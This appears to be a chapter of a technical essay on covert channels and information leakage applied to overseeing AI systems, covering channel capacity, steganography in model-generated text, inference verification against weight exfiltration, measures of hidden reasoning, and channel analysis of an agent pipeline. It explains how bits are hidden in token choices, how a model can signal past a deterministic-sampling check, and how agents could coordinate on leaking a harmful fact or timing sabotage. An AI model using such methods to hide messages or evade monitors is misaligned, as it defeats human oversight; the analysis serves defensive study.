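On a shared machine, other people's programs also fill tables and delay replies, so the receiver sometimes misreads a signal. Counting signals is then not enough. What matters is how much the receiver's observation reduces their uncertainty about what the sender did, and mutual information measures this:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Here X is the sender's input and Y is what the receiver observes. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The two versions of the formula are equivalent.

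Mutual information depends on how often the sender uses each possible input. The capacity is the highest value the sender can reach by choosing those proportions:

C = max I(X;Y) over all distributions of X.

Shannon proved that codes can make errors arbitrarily rare at any rate below the channel capacity C, and that no code can do this at rates above C. An overseer who knows C can therefore bound the rate of reliable communication without knowing which code the sender uses.

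Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, applied these definitions to a computer system, using a machine that stores a single 0 or 1. Any user can flip the stored value, and the receiver looks at it from time to time. To send a 1, the sender flips it once between two looks, and to send a 0, the sender does nothing. Other users also flip it. If q is the probability that they do so an even number of times, in which case their flips cancel out, the capacity is

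C = 1 − H(q)

bits per look, where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. If nobody else uses the machine, q is 1 and the capacity is a full bit. With q = 0.9, the receiver reads nine bits in ten correctly, but the capacity drops to 0.53, because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong and the sender has to spend part of the signal on correcting them. With q = 0.75 the capacity is 0.19. With q = 0.5 it is zero, since the receiver would see the same mixture of 0s and 1s whatever the sender did.

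This last result holds only if the receiver doesn't know what the other users did. A receiver who knows their actions, or controls their programs, can undo their flips and recover the full bit. The original definition of noninterference assumes this worst case, so the machine violates it even when q is 0.5. Millen proved that noninterference guarantees zero mutual information if the sender acts independently of the other users, and that mutual information can also be zero without noninterference. Like the other users' flips, the random numbers used in sampling from a language model hide the sender's signal only from a receiver who doesn't know them.

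Noise also lowers the capacity of the timing channel with one-tick and two-tick replies. Moskowitz and Miller added random delays, so that the receiver reads a 0 as a 1 whenever the reply takes two ticks or more. A 1 always arrives correctly. In the version that sets aside two ticks per bit, the capacity falls from 0.5 to about 0.38 bits per tick if a tenth of the 0s are misread, and to 0.16 if half of them are. The channel can therefore have a small capacity during the day and, as Moskowitz notes, a larger one at night, when few people are using the machine.

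### The entropy limit on text

For text, the corresponding question is how much a sender can hide in the wording of an answer. Suppose the receiver knows the prompt P and reads the answer Y, which contains a hidden message M. Then

I(M;Y|P) = H(Y|P) − H(Y|P,M) ≤ H(Y|P).

The wording of an answer can carry no more information than the conditional entropy of the output given the prompt. This entropy is the sum of each token's average entropy given the prompt and the preceding tokens. If an answer has 200 tokens with an average entropy of 2 bits each, the limit is 400 bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key or 50 characters of text at 8 bits each. A thousand such answers could carry up to 50 kilobytes.

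Two bits per token is only an assumption, and the true value varies with the model, its settings and the task. For *L2 · M = C2 Large Language Models Are Covert Channels* (2025), Gaure, Koffas and colleagues asked a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to write a humorous story in the style of Shakespeare. The entropy averaged roughly 1.15 bits per token over about a million tokens. At that rate, 200 tokens could carry 230 bits, slightly too few for the encryption key. The older GPT-2 had a much higher entropy.

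Their method uses this entropy to hide a message. Suppose the next token is "big" with probability 0.5, "large" with 0.25 and "huge" with 0.25. The sender divides the tokens into two groups of equal probability, with "big" in one and "large" and "huge" in the other. If the next bit of the message is 0, the sender writes "big". If it is 1, the sender uses a further bit to choose between "large" and "huge". Someone who runs the same model on the same prompt can work out the groups and read the bits back. If the message looks like random bits, as an encrypted one does, each word appears with the probability the model gives it, and a token carries 1.5 bits on average, the full entropy.

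In practice, the probabilities rarely divide into equal groups. The sender has to leave many tokens unused to make the groups nearly equal; otherwise the message changes how often words appear, which a statistical test can detect. In texts of 1,000 tokens, Gaure and colleagues could hide about 0.9 bits per token with Llama and 2.8 with GPT-2 without much risk of detection by their test. In a more sensitive check on Llama, the results did not look random until the rate fell below about 0.5 bits per token.

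The 400-bit limit also assumes that the answers follow the distribution used to calculate it. A sender who could choose any of 50,000 tokens at every step could send 15.6 bits per token, or over 3,000 bits in 200 tokens, but the result would be gibberish that any reader would notice. An untrusted model could instead write text that is only slightly more varied than expected, and an overseer who calculated the limit from another model's probabilities would then underestimate it.

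Deterministic sampling can reduce the channel's capacity to zero. If the operator fixes the random numbers in advance and keeps a trusted copy of the model on another computer, the copy can run the same prompt with the same random numbers and produce the one answer that an uncompromised server would have given. If the operator rejects any other answer, the entropy is zero, so whoever controls the server can't hide anything in the choice of words.

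*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) applies this idea to an attacker who has taken over a server and wants to smuggle out the model's weights in its answers. Without a check, existing methods can use nearly all of the text's entropy. With the check, the attacker could use less than 0.5% of the information for one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200. If the same fraction applied to the 400-bit answer, about 2 bits would be left. Some capacity remains because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently between runs, which sometimes changes a token. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found such differences in 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens from honest servers, depending on the model. Checking can therefore limit the channel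 but not close it, and a small secret could still get out.

The check doesn't work if the model is the sender, a case Rinberg and colleagues exclude. Suppose a hidden system prompt records whether a client is bankrupt, and the model begins its answers with "Certainly" if so and "Of course" if not. The trusted copy has the same system prompt and weights, so it produces the same word and the answer passes. The receiver still learns one bit. A receiver who doesn't know the secret is uncertain about the output even though the software is deterministic, and all of that uncertainty can be about the secret. A teacher's trait also passes the check, because it is in the weights of both copies. Deterministic sampling stops the server from adding a message, but it doesn't remove information the model puts into its answers.

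### What a receiver has actually learned

An experimenter can also start from the other end and calculate how much information a receiver gained. Suppose one agent knows which of four equally likely states is the true one, as in some games that researchers use to test for secret signalling, and another agent has to guess it from the first agent's messages. Before reading them, the second agent is missing 2 bits. If it then guesses correctly 80% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other three states, the uncertainty that remains is

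−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 3 ≈ 1.04 bits.

The first two terms measure the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the last measures the uncertainty about which of the other three states is true if the guess is wrong. The agent has gained 2 − 1.04 = 0.96 bits. With 40% accuracy it would gain only 0.08 bits, and with 25%, the accuracy of blind guessing, it would gain none.

A given accuracy conveys the least information when errors are spread evenly across the wrong states. If the agent always confused each state with the same other state, a guess would rule out the remaining two, and 80% accuracy would convey 1.28 bits. An experimenter who knows only the accuracy can therefore report 0.96 bits as a minimum. Calculating the gain from a full table of states and guesses would include any information above that minimum, but small samples inflate the estimate. Over 100 rounds,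 an agent that guesses blindly will seem to have gained about 0.06 bits on average, because the calculation counts chance patterns in the table as information.

Both results are rates measured with a particular sender, receiver and code, so they give only lower bounds on what the channel can carry. A guarantee needs an upper bound that holds for every code, including ones that nobody has thought of. If the 400-bit limit applies to an answer, no code can carry more than 400 bits in the answer's wording. A better pair of agents might reach 2 bits in a game where an experiment measured 0.96, and when an experiment finds no communication, the agents may just not have found a code.

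Moskowitz noted that a Trojan horse using the timing channel will send less than the capacity if it doesn't know the best code, so a security officer who relied on the lower figure could be too optimistic. The danger was small in that case because using 0s and 1s equally often comes very close to the capacity. The difference can be much larger on a busy machine. Gligor reports that other programs can reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75%, so a channel measured at 25 bits per second might carry 100 when the machine is quiet. The guide therefore tells developers to calculate the maximum as if there were no noise, the sender and receiver had the machine to themselves, and they lost no time coordinating. The official bandwidth limits apply to maximums calculated this way.

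The 0.9 bits per token that Gaure and colleagues achieved is also a measured rate, and it comes from one fairly simple way of grouping tokens. Perfectly secure methods based on couplings can get closer to the full entropy. An overseer who wants a guarantee has to use the entropy and make sure that the assumptions behind it hold.

### Training runs as a channel

An upper bound for training is easy to find but of little practical use. The 10,000 lists of numbers in the experiments with cat-loving teachers can carry nearly a million bits. Suppose a teacher loves one of 19 animals, all equally likely as far as the developer knows. Selecting one of them takes

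log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 bits,

however large the dataset that carries it. If the developer could somehow remove 99.9% of the dataset's capacity, about 1,000 bits would remain, over 200 times as much as the selection needs.

The 4.25 bits cover only the choice among traits that the student could already show. Just as the owner in Lampson's example needed to know what the cents on the bill stood for, a student needs some idea of what loving owls means before a few bits can specify it. A student that had never encountered the trait would need a description of it, which takes far more bits.

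If T is the teacher's trait, D the training data and B the student's behaviour, and the data are the only thing that connects the student to the trait, then

I(T;B) ≤ I(T;D) ≤ H(T) = 4.25 bits.

Whatever the training method, the student cannot learn more about the trait than the data contain, and the data can contain at most 4.25 bits, which is all there is to know about the trait. This limit does not determine how many bits a particular training run will transfer, and on that question the comparison with an ordinary channel starts to fail.

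In the timing channel, both sides know what one tick and two ticks mean, but nobody chose or knows which features of a list of numbers are associated with owls. Millen's method can't be applied here because the overseer can't list the symbols or time them. Shannon's upper bound would still be valid, because it doesn't depend on the code, but calculating anything tighter than H(T) requires the probability of each possible dataset for each trait. A developer with the teacher's probabilities could estimate these for the trait in question, but not for traits that nobody has thought of, because there is no teacher to compare with.

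Each use of this channel is also a whole training run. Capacity describes what a sender can achieve over many uses, where errors average out and codes can correct them, but a developer may train a given student only once. Gligor uses the term "transient channel" for one that passes a fixed amount of data and then ceases to exist, and notes that the usual calculations apply only to channels that can go on indefinitely. A transient channel still matters if it passes a large amount of data. For traits, a small average can be misleading. If students picked up the right one of the 19 traits in 20% of runs and otherwise showed one of the other 18 at random, the average information gain would be only 0.19 bits per run, even though one run in five would produce a model with the teacher's trait.

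Measuring the average would also require many training runs. A table of 19 taught traits against 19 shown traits has 361 cells, so doing several runs for each would mean training thousands of students.

The biggest difficulty is that capacity normally assumes the best possible decoder, whereas a student's decoder depends on its starting weights and training settings. For example, the preferences that Nief and colleagues studied passed only under some training settings. A rate measured with one student is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another, and changing the training method may make a harmless dataset harmful. The upper bound avoids this problem, but for a single trait it shows only that the whole trait might pass.

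### Measuring hidden content by its use

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more a text helps a receiver who can decode it than one who cannot, instead of how much the text could carry. Unlike Cachin's test, this measure does not require a model of innocent text. It can work even against perfectly secure steganography, because a hidden message normally has a purpose and should change what the receiver does.

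Their starting point is usable information. Encrypting a text doesn't destroy the information in it, but makes it useless to anyone without the key. To measure how useful a message is, the overseer sets a task with known answers and a score, such as the share of answers that are correct. The usable information in a message Z for some agent is the improvement in the best score that the agent can reach:

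I = U(with Z) − U(without Z).

The overseer measures this for the Receiver, which may know the code, and for a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. The steganographic gap is the difference between them,

Δ = I(Receiver) − I(Sentinel),

and dividing it by I(Receiver) gives the share of the usable information that only the Receiver can get at. A value of 0 means that the message is equally useful to both, and 1 that it helps only the Receiver.

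In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to follow a series of coin flips while writing their reasoning in code words. One model used "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Its own reasoning improved its accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same text improved the accuracy of a Sentinel that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon" by 37 points, so the normalised gap was 1 − 37/52 ≈ 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for a second Sentinel, which had trained on the same task without code words. When the Receiver was a model that used only "Sun" and "Moon", the gap to this second Sentinel was 0.70. The Sentinel did not know two code words in both this case and the one with a gap of 0.29, so counting unknown words cannot replace testing what a Sentinel can do.

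In a second experiment, which came closer to real concealment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it wrote programs with a backdoor that a secret input would open. The Receiver and the Sentinel each had to recover this input from the reasoning. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 did better than ones based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because they shared tendencies with the model that wrote the cipher. The most capable model available may therefore not make the best Sentinel.

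The gap also depends on the task. In another test, the researchers applied Rot13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later, to a model's reasoning about mathematics and other subjects. The cipher leaves digits unchanged, and these were enough to find the right answer, so the gap on that task stayed near zero. The gap rose sharply when the task was to detect whether the text contained remarks about being under evaluation. An overseer who had set only the first task would have concluded that the text hid nothing.

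Unlike capacity, this measure depends on how much the hidden information helps with the task. A single hidden bit that tells the Receiver which of two answers is right can produce a big gap, whereas thousands of hidden bits that are irrelevant to the task produce none. The measure is therefore more relevant than a bit count if the overseer knows which harm to look for. It is also a measured rate rather than an upper bound. The gap is defined by each agent's best possible performance, but in practice the researchers estimate it from how the models respond to prompts. If the prompts don't elicit the Receiver's best performance, the researchers will miss hidden content, and if they don't elicit the Sentinel's best, the researchers will see hidden content where there is none. An untrusted Receiver could also do badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues argue that it would have to match the Sentinel's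 level to avoid suspicion, which is harder if it doesn't know which Sentinel the overseer is using.

The method also requires that the overseer can show both agents the same message, that they can respond without doing real damage, and that the effect appears during the test. Messages between agents can often meet these conditions. Training data meet them less easily, because the overseer has to train a model before seeing any effect, and a trait may appear only on questions unrelated to the data.

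Anthropic has used training in a related test for coded reasoning. Its researchers have another model paraphrase a trained model's reasoning, then fine-tune two copies of the original base model, one on each version. If the copy trained on the unparaphrased text performs better, the wording may have contained something that the paraphrase removed. Anwar and colleagues object that a code might survive paraphrasing, and that a paraphrase might lose legitimate steps of reasoning. They add that the base model may fail to learn the code from a limited number of examples. The test would then find no difference, even though the model that wrote the text could read the hidden content.

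## Arguments that a small channel can do large harm

The harm from a leak depends on what the leaked bits encode as well as on how many there are. A channel that carries 1 bit per second can pass a 128-bit encryption key in a little over two minutes. At a thousandth of that rate, the key takes about a day and a half. A one-megabyte file would take three months even at the higher rate, so a low rate protects the file fairly well, unless the thief already has an encrypted copy and needs only the key.

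### Short messages through a channel with zero capacity

Shannon's capacity is a long-run rate, which can be zero even if a channel works perfectly at first. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the example of a noiseless channel that slows down with use. The sender can send a 0 or a 1 each time. The first symbol takes 1 tick, the second 2, the third 4, and every later symbol takes twice as long as the one before. After n symbols, the sender has chosen among 2ⁿ messages and used 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. The capacity is therefore

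C = lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0 as n grows.

The channel has zero capacity, yet the receiver gets 4 bits without error in 15 ticks. If a tick lasts 10 milliseconds, 10 bits take about ten seconds and 20 bits just under three hours, but a 128-bit key would take about 10²⁹ years. The channel is therefore too slow to leak the key but fast enough to leak a yes-or-no answer. Another channel in the paper also has zero capacity, although it carries 100 bits in the first tick, because it carries only noise after that.

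Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity, which they still thought was the right measure for long files sent over long periods. The criterion combines the length of the message in bits, the time it takes, and its fidelity, meaning how accurately it arrives. A system's owner might decide that no ten-bit message may get out within an hour with 90% fidelity, and could tighten the rule for more sensitive data.

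This criterion suits a one-off training run better than capacity does. The message might be one of 19 possible favourite animals, the time might be one run, and the fidelity might be the share of runs in which the student acquires the teacher's trait. The criterion helps the developer state what is tolerable, but not find out how often the trait passes to the student.

### The chance of guessing a secret

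Average leakage can also mislead when the secret is long. Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a program's output reveals about its secret input, and by 2009 most researchers in the field measured this with Shannon's mutual information. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) showed that this measure can rank two programs in the wrong order.

Suppose the secret is a random 128-bit key. An all-or-nothing program prints the whole key if its last three bits are 0, which is true of one key in eight, and otherwise prints the number 1. A partial program always prints the last 17 bits. By Shannon's measure, the all-or-nothing program leaks slightly less, about 16.2 bits compared with 17. But it reveals the whole key one time in eight, while someone who reads the partial program's output has only one chance in 2¹¹¹ of guessing the key.

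Smith proposed measuring the chance of guessing the secret in one try, which is the probability of its most likely value:

V(X) = max P(X = x) over all values x.

After the program has run, V is the chance of guessing the key in one try, averaged over the possible outputs. Min-entropy, log₂(1/V), expresses this chance in bits, and the leak is how far it falls. The key starts with 128 bits of min-entropy. The all-or-nothing program leaves about 3, so it leaks about 125, while the partial program still leaks 17.

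Smith acknowledged that one number cannot describe every threat. A program that always prints all but the last three bits of the key also leaks 125 bits. Its reader needs at most eight tries to find the key, so this program is more dangerous if the reader can keep guessing. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be worse, because its reader knows when to guess.

Small leaks of the same measured size can also add up to different totals. Suppose one program answers whether a guess equals the secret, and another answers whether the guess is larger than the secret. By Smith's measure, each answer leaks one bit. But 128 well-chosen guesses to the second program reveal any 128-bit secret, while 128 guesses to the first usually rule out only 128 of the 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

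The example of the two programs is a stronger objection to average leakage than to capacity. Smith proved that if a program uses no randomness and all secrets are equally likely, the new measure equals the channel's capacity. The all-or-nothing program has about 2¹²⁵ possible outputs, so its capacity is about 125 bits, and an overseer who calculated that would have noticed the danger.

### Gain functions

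An adversary can profit without guessing the whole secret. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, therefore let the analyst specify what each guess is worth. A gain function g(w, x) gives the adversary's gain from guess w when the secret is x. The best expected gain before any leak is

V = max Σ P(x) g(w, x) over all guesses w,

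where the sum runs over all secrets x. The analyst calculates the same quantity after the leak and compares the two. A gain function can reward a guess that is close to the secret, or one that gets some part or property of it right.

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, consider a database of 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords and a program that reveals one user's password. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. The chance of guessing one user's password, when the adversary can choose which user, rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, so a measure based on ratios gives 10 bits in either case. Subtracting the adversary's expected gain before the leak from the expected gain after it distinguishes the two cases.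 If the gains are in money, this difference is what the leak is worth to the adversary.

The number of bits in an output does limit harm in one respect. Alvim and colleagues cite an earlier theorem which implies that an output with 2ᵇ possible values can multiply the adversary's expected gain by at most 2ᵇ, provided the gain is never negative. Someone without the output could pick one of the 2ᵇ values at random and act as if they had received it. They would pick the right value once in 2ᵇ times on average, so they could already expect at least 1/2ᵇ of the gain they would get with the output.

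One bit can therefore at most double the expected gain. If a company wants to know which of 1,024 employees is an informer, one bit raises its chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 1,024 to 2 in 1,024. If it wants to know whether a particular employee is the informer, and thinks yes and no are equally likely, one bit raises that chance from 50% to 100%.

Even one bit of information can make sabotage worthwhile when acting at the wrong time would bring a large loss. Suppose a saboteur would gain $1 million by acting while a guard is away and lose $10 million by acting while the guard is there, and the two are equally likely. Without information, the saboteur does best to do nothing. One bit that reveals whether the guard is there lets the saboteur act only when the guard is away, for an average gain of $500,000.

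### The strategic confinement problem

Schroeder de Witt describes how two learned agents could agree on what a short message is about. The argument starts with the customer who cannot write the bill and has only a limit on how many bits it leaks. Suppose the service and its owner can both reason and know a good deal about the world. People with shared knowledge can often coordinate without talking. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main railway station, because each expects the other to think of it. An obvious choice of this kind is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

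The service reads the customer's loan file and identifies the fact that would do the most damage if the service's owner knew it, perhaps whether the customer is likely to default. The owner has not seen the file but can work out which fact to expect, so both settle on the same question without exchanging anything. Picking that question out of 1,024 possibilities would otherwise take ten bits. The bill only has to carry the answer, which takes one bit for a yes-or-no question. For example, an odd number of cents could mean yes.

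The loan file may contain millions of bits, and a limit of one bit per bill would still be correct, but it would not protect the customer from the disclosure that matters most. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), which describes a monitor for everything an agent sends out, shows why this is a current concern. It treats a covert-channel claim as "a capacity claim" and measures the capacity that remains. Schroeder de Witt objects to the further step of taking low capacity as evidence of low harm.

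One bit can also start a joint action. Suppose two agents know that a theft will work only if both act at the same moment. They then need only a signal that means "now". Schroeder de Witt connects this with Robert Aumann's 1974 work in game theory, in which a mediator's short private recommendations can lead players to one of many joint plans.

The weakest step is agreeing on a code. Shared expectations have to settle both what an odd number of cents means and which question it answers, and that is much less obvious than the railway station. *Despite Instructions* gives some evidence that expectations agents share before they interact can start a code, and that feedback overturns those expectations when they mislead. Schroeder de Witt also cites experiments in which language models settle on the same obvious choices, but notes preliminary evidence that success depends on repeated interaction,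 common knowledge and shared artefacts.

A dishonest owner could write an ordinary program that sends only the answer about default, and Lampson wanted confinement to hold even for programs written to escape it. Schroeder de Witt therefore also draws too sharp a contrast in arguing that nothing in a specified program favors a credit score over any other fragment of the file. Learned agents differ because nobody has to choose the fact or plant the code beforehand. The agent can choose the fact after reading the file, and could do the same with a medical record that nobody had prepared it for.

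### When low leakage still means low harm

A limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm, in Schroeder de Witt's account, if at least one of three conditions holds:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The sender and receiver share too little to settle on a harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact they could choose.

An operator can hardly assume that an untrusted model has no strategy. Showing that two models share too little knowledge to coordinate is also difficult, because models from different developers may have learned from much the same public text.

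Ordinary measures to limit the channel's capacity may be enough if the harm is spread over many bits, as with a long customer list. A single diagnosis is much harder to protect, because if one client in a hundred has the condition, the entropy of whether a given client has it is only about 0.08 bits.

Keeping the information a channel carries just below the entropy is not enough either. If yes and no are equally likely, the answer has an entropy of one bit, and a channel that carries half a bit about it could still let the receiver guess correctly 89% of the time. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter requirement, that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

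For some narrow tasks, the channel can be made very small. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) tested a restricted message format that let through at most 0.028 bits about a private yes-or-no fact, so a receiver could guess the fact correctly at most about 60% of the time. But this limit applies to a single message. If the sender can signal about the same fact repeatedly, the limits for 36 messages add up to a full bit.

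### What the argument adds to gain functions

Gain functions already separate leakage from harm, as Schroeder de Witt acknowledges, claiming novelty only for the argument's implications for confinement. Schroeder de Witt argues that in the existing frameworks an outside analyst sets the value of information, whereas strategic agents choose which fact to send based on the effect it will have.

This is only partly right, because an analyst need not know the adversary's values. In 2014, Alvim and colleagues calculated the largest leak over a class of gain functions. They gave the example of a person's favourite dish, which may seem harmless until medical research connects diet with a disease. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2024) takes the maximum over all randomised functions of the secret, so the analyst need not specify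 which fact the adversary wants. Capacity calculations already allow for a sender who uses the best possible code.

Most of the mathematics for a sender who picks the worst fact therefore existed before the note. The note adds a reason to expect such a sender among ordinary learned agents, even if nobody has given them a code. It also identifies a mistake that a designer could make even after calculating capacity correctly.

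### Whether a more capable overseer could keep up

Schroeder de Witt argues that better oversight may not offset better signalling between agents, because the two sides do not benefit from improvement in the same way. A better overseer can interpret messages, probe agents and narrow channels more effectively, but agents can counter each of these. They can hide messages with undetectable steganography, authenticate each other so that an overseer cannot pose as a partner, and use whatever channel remains to send the most harmful fact. Their own improvements directly help them to hide messages, coordinate and choose what to send.

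The reply is convincing about overseers who only read messages or limit how many are sent. However, it overlooks that if a fact is so obvious that two agents can settle on it without talking, an overseer with the same general knowledge can probably predict it too. The bank could remove the likelihood of default from the file before the service reads it, provided the task does not require it and the service cannot infer it from the rest. The bank could also test whether the owner's decisions change when that likelihood changes.

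This works less well if the agents have associations that people don't share. For example, two copies of one model might find the same obscure choice obvious. An overseer with access to another copy could ask it what it would choose, but an untrusted model might not answer honestly.

Schroeder de Witt recommends designing systems so that harm stays limited even when agents communicate. For the loan file, this might mean requiring a person's approval before the owner can change the customer's terms. Watching for the effects of a leak can help only if they become visible before the damage is done. Schroeder de Witt also suggests controlling what agents know in common, but concedes that it is unclear what instruments could do this.

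### Traits that nobody chose to send

A teacher model that passes on a trait through lists of numbers does not choose the most damaging thing to send. The sender is therefore not strategic, and under that condition Schroeder de Witt's reasoning implies that a small leak should do little harm. This is plausible for confidential records. If one bit leaks by accident from a file of several million, it is unlikely to be the bit about default.

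The assumption that a small leak does little harm is much less plausible for training, where the harm lies in what the student model becomes. Choosing between two equally likely dispositions that a student can already show takes one bit, whether the choice is between loving cats and loving dogs or between honesty and habitual lying. The developer cannot tell from the size of the leak which kind of choice it settled. A low bit count therefore does not guarantee low harm, even when the sender has no plan.

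If a teacher model passes on traits strategically, a developer has to prepare for the worst trait the data could carry. If the transmission is accidental, the developer can reasonably start from the traits the teacher is likely to have, many of which may be harmless. This reasoning fails if someone deliberately gives a teacher a harmful trait and publishes its innocent-looking outputs for other developers to train on, because that person would have chosen the trait for the damage it could do, even though the teacher intended nothing.

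## The record of secure operating systems: finding and narrowing channels

From the 1970s to the 1990s, manufacturers who wanted to sell operating systems for military secrets had to find the covert channels in them, measure each one, and close or narrow it where they could. The US Defense Department set out its requirements in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, which sorted systems into classes. From class B2 upwards, manufacturers had to search thoroughly for storage channels and estimate the highest rate of each. Class B3 added timing channels, and A1, the top class, required formal methods (mathematical specification and analysis).

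These systems could run any untrusted program. The manufacturer had to analyse only the supervisor, which was ordinary software with a known list of functions.

### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

Engineers at first found most covert channels by ad hoc searching. In 1983, Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, gave them a procedure:

1. List every resource that more than one program can read or change, and split it into attributes, such as a file's size and whether the file is locked. Each attribute gets a row.
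2. List every operation that a program can ask the system to perform. Each operation gets a column.
3. Write R where an operation reads an attribute and M where it modifies one.
4. Add the indirect reads. Suppose logging in reads the password file and updates a list of active users, and another operation reads that list. The second operation might reveal something about passwords, so it also gets an R in the password row. Repeat this until there is nothing left to add.
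5. Examine every row that contains both an R and an M.

A storage channel needs a sender that can change the attribute, a receiver that can detect the change, and a way to start both and keep them synchronized. A timing channel also needs a clock, and the sender must be able to vary how long the receiver waits. The analyst can dismiss a case if policy already lets the sender write to the receiver, if the receiver learns nothing new, or if sender and receiver are the same program. Anything left is a potential channel, and the analyst must then work out how two programs would use it, which Kemmerer acknowledged takes imagination.

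Kemmerer tried the method on a toy system with eight file operations. Five attributes had both an R and an M, and two of them were potential channels, both similar to Lampson's signalling through open files. The example also showed that a written description can miss a channel. The description let any number of programs have a file open, but in a working system the list of those programs might have limited space, and a sender could then signal by filling it.

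For a timing channel, Kemmerer added a row for the system clock and an operation that lets a program give up the processor early. The sender transmits n bits at a time by keeping the processor for up to 2ⁿ microseconds. If switching between programs takes a millisecond and nothing else is running, Kemmerer's upper limit on the rate is

n / (0.001 + 2ⁿ × 10⁻⁶) bits per second.

This gives 998 bits per second for one bit at a time and 6,369 for eight. For fourteen, the rate drops to 805 because the receiver spends most of the time waiting. The matrix is generally less useful for timing channels, and UT Austin's *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides, recommends it only for storage channels. In Kemmerer's example, every original operation has an R in the clock row, so that row does little to narrow the search.

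Kemmerer and others also used the method on a real product, a secure front end that connected a computer to a network. The fastest channel they found could carry 5,000 bits per second in the worst case, and a typical channel could carry 20. The designers then changed the front end to block or slow these channels.

### What the searches missed and what they cost

Kemmerer did not claim that the matrix would reveal every channel. Gligor describes a later test that analyzed three variables in Secure Xenix twice, once with a matrix based on the reference manuals and once with an automated tool that read the source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Reading the source code by hand was more reliable but took two programmer-years for Secure Xenix.

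Tools that applied rules like Denning's to a formal specification had the opposite problem of raising many false alarms. For SCOMP, a secure Honeywell system, one tool could not prove 68 flows legal, but only 14 of them caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false alarms. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied the matrix and a noninterference analysis to the design of another Honeywell system, the Secure Ada Target. They found strengths and weaknesses in each method and used these to draw up criteria for an ideal tool.

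### A matrix for an AI pipeline

The same procedure works for the software around a language model. Suppose the consultancy with rival clients North and South gives each client its own copy of an untrusted agent. Both copies run code on the same machine and install software through one package cache, a server that keeps every package after the first download. Each copy keeps its memory in its own folder of notes. The consultancy also collects the agents' answers in a dataset and trains a student model on them on a different machine. Nothing about North may reach South's copy, and the student should learn the work without acquiring any unwanted trait.

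| | Start session | Save note | Install package | Run code | Record answer | Train student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | | | | | M | R |
| Package cache | r | r | R, M | r | r | r |
| Agent memory | R | r, M | r | r | r | r |
| Processor cache | r | r | r | R, M | r | r |

An engineer could fill in the eight capital letters from the software's documentation. For example, starting a session loads the agent's notes, and installing a package depends on what the cache holds and also adds to it.

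The fifteen small letters are there because nobody can specify what the agent will write in a note, even though the documentation explains how the software stores one. Kemmerer faced a similar problem when a specification left a result open, and the rule was to assume the worst and mark every attribute as read. Here it is enough to mark every attribute that the agent could have observed. The indirect reads then spread further, because training reads the dataset, which contains the agent's answers, and those answers may depend on anything the agent observed. Even the state of the package cache could therefore affect the student.

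The package cache is a potential channel between the clients. North's copy can send a 1 by installing an obscure package and a 0 by not installing it. South's copy later requests the same package and times its arrival. Each package works only once, because it then stays in the cache, but a thousand obscure packages could carry a thousand bits. Giving each client a separate cache closes this channel but requires more storage and downloads. The processor cache is also a potential timing channel, since both copies run code on one machine and can read a clock.

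The sender and receiver in the agent memory row are the same copy, so Kemmerer's rules allow the analyst to dismiss the row. That would be a mistake if the consultancy later moved North's copy to South's account without emptying the folder.

Policy allows the agents' answers to reach the student through the dataset, so the analyst would dismiss this row as well, even though it is the one a trait would pass through. The matrix is a good way to find paths that should not exist, but it does not help detect content hidden on a necessary path.

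### The Orange Book's thresholds

Once engineers had a list of channels and their rates, they had to decide which channels mattered. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the Orange Book, classes a rate above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as an ordinary device could print it. The guideline treats rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, since such channels were often built deep into the design and expensive to slow down. Where possible, administrators should also be able to audit any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

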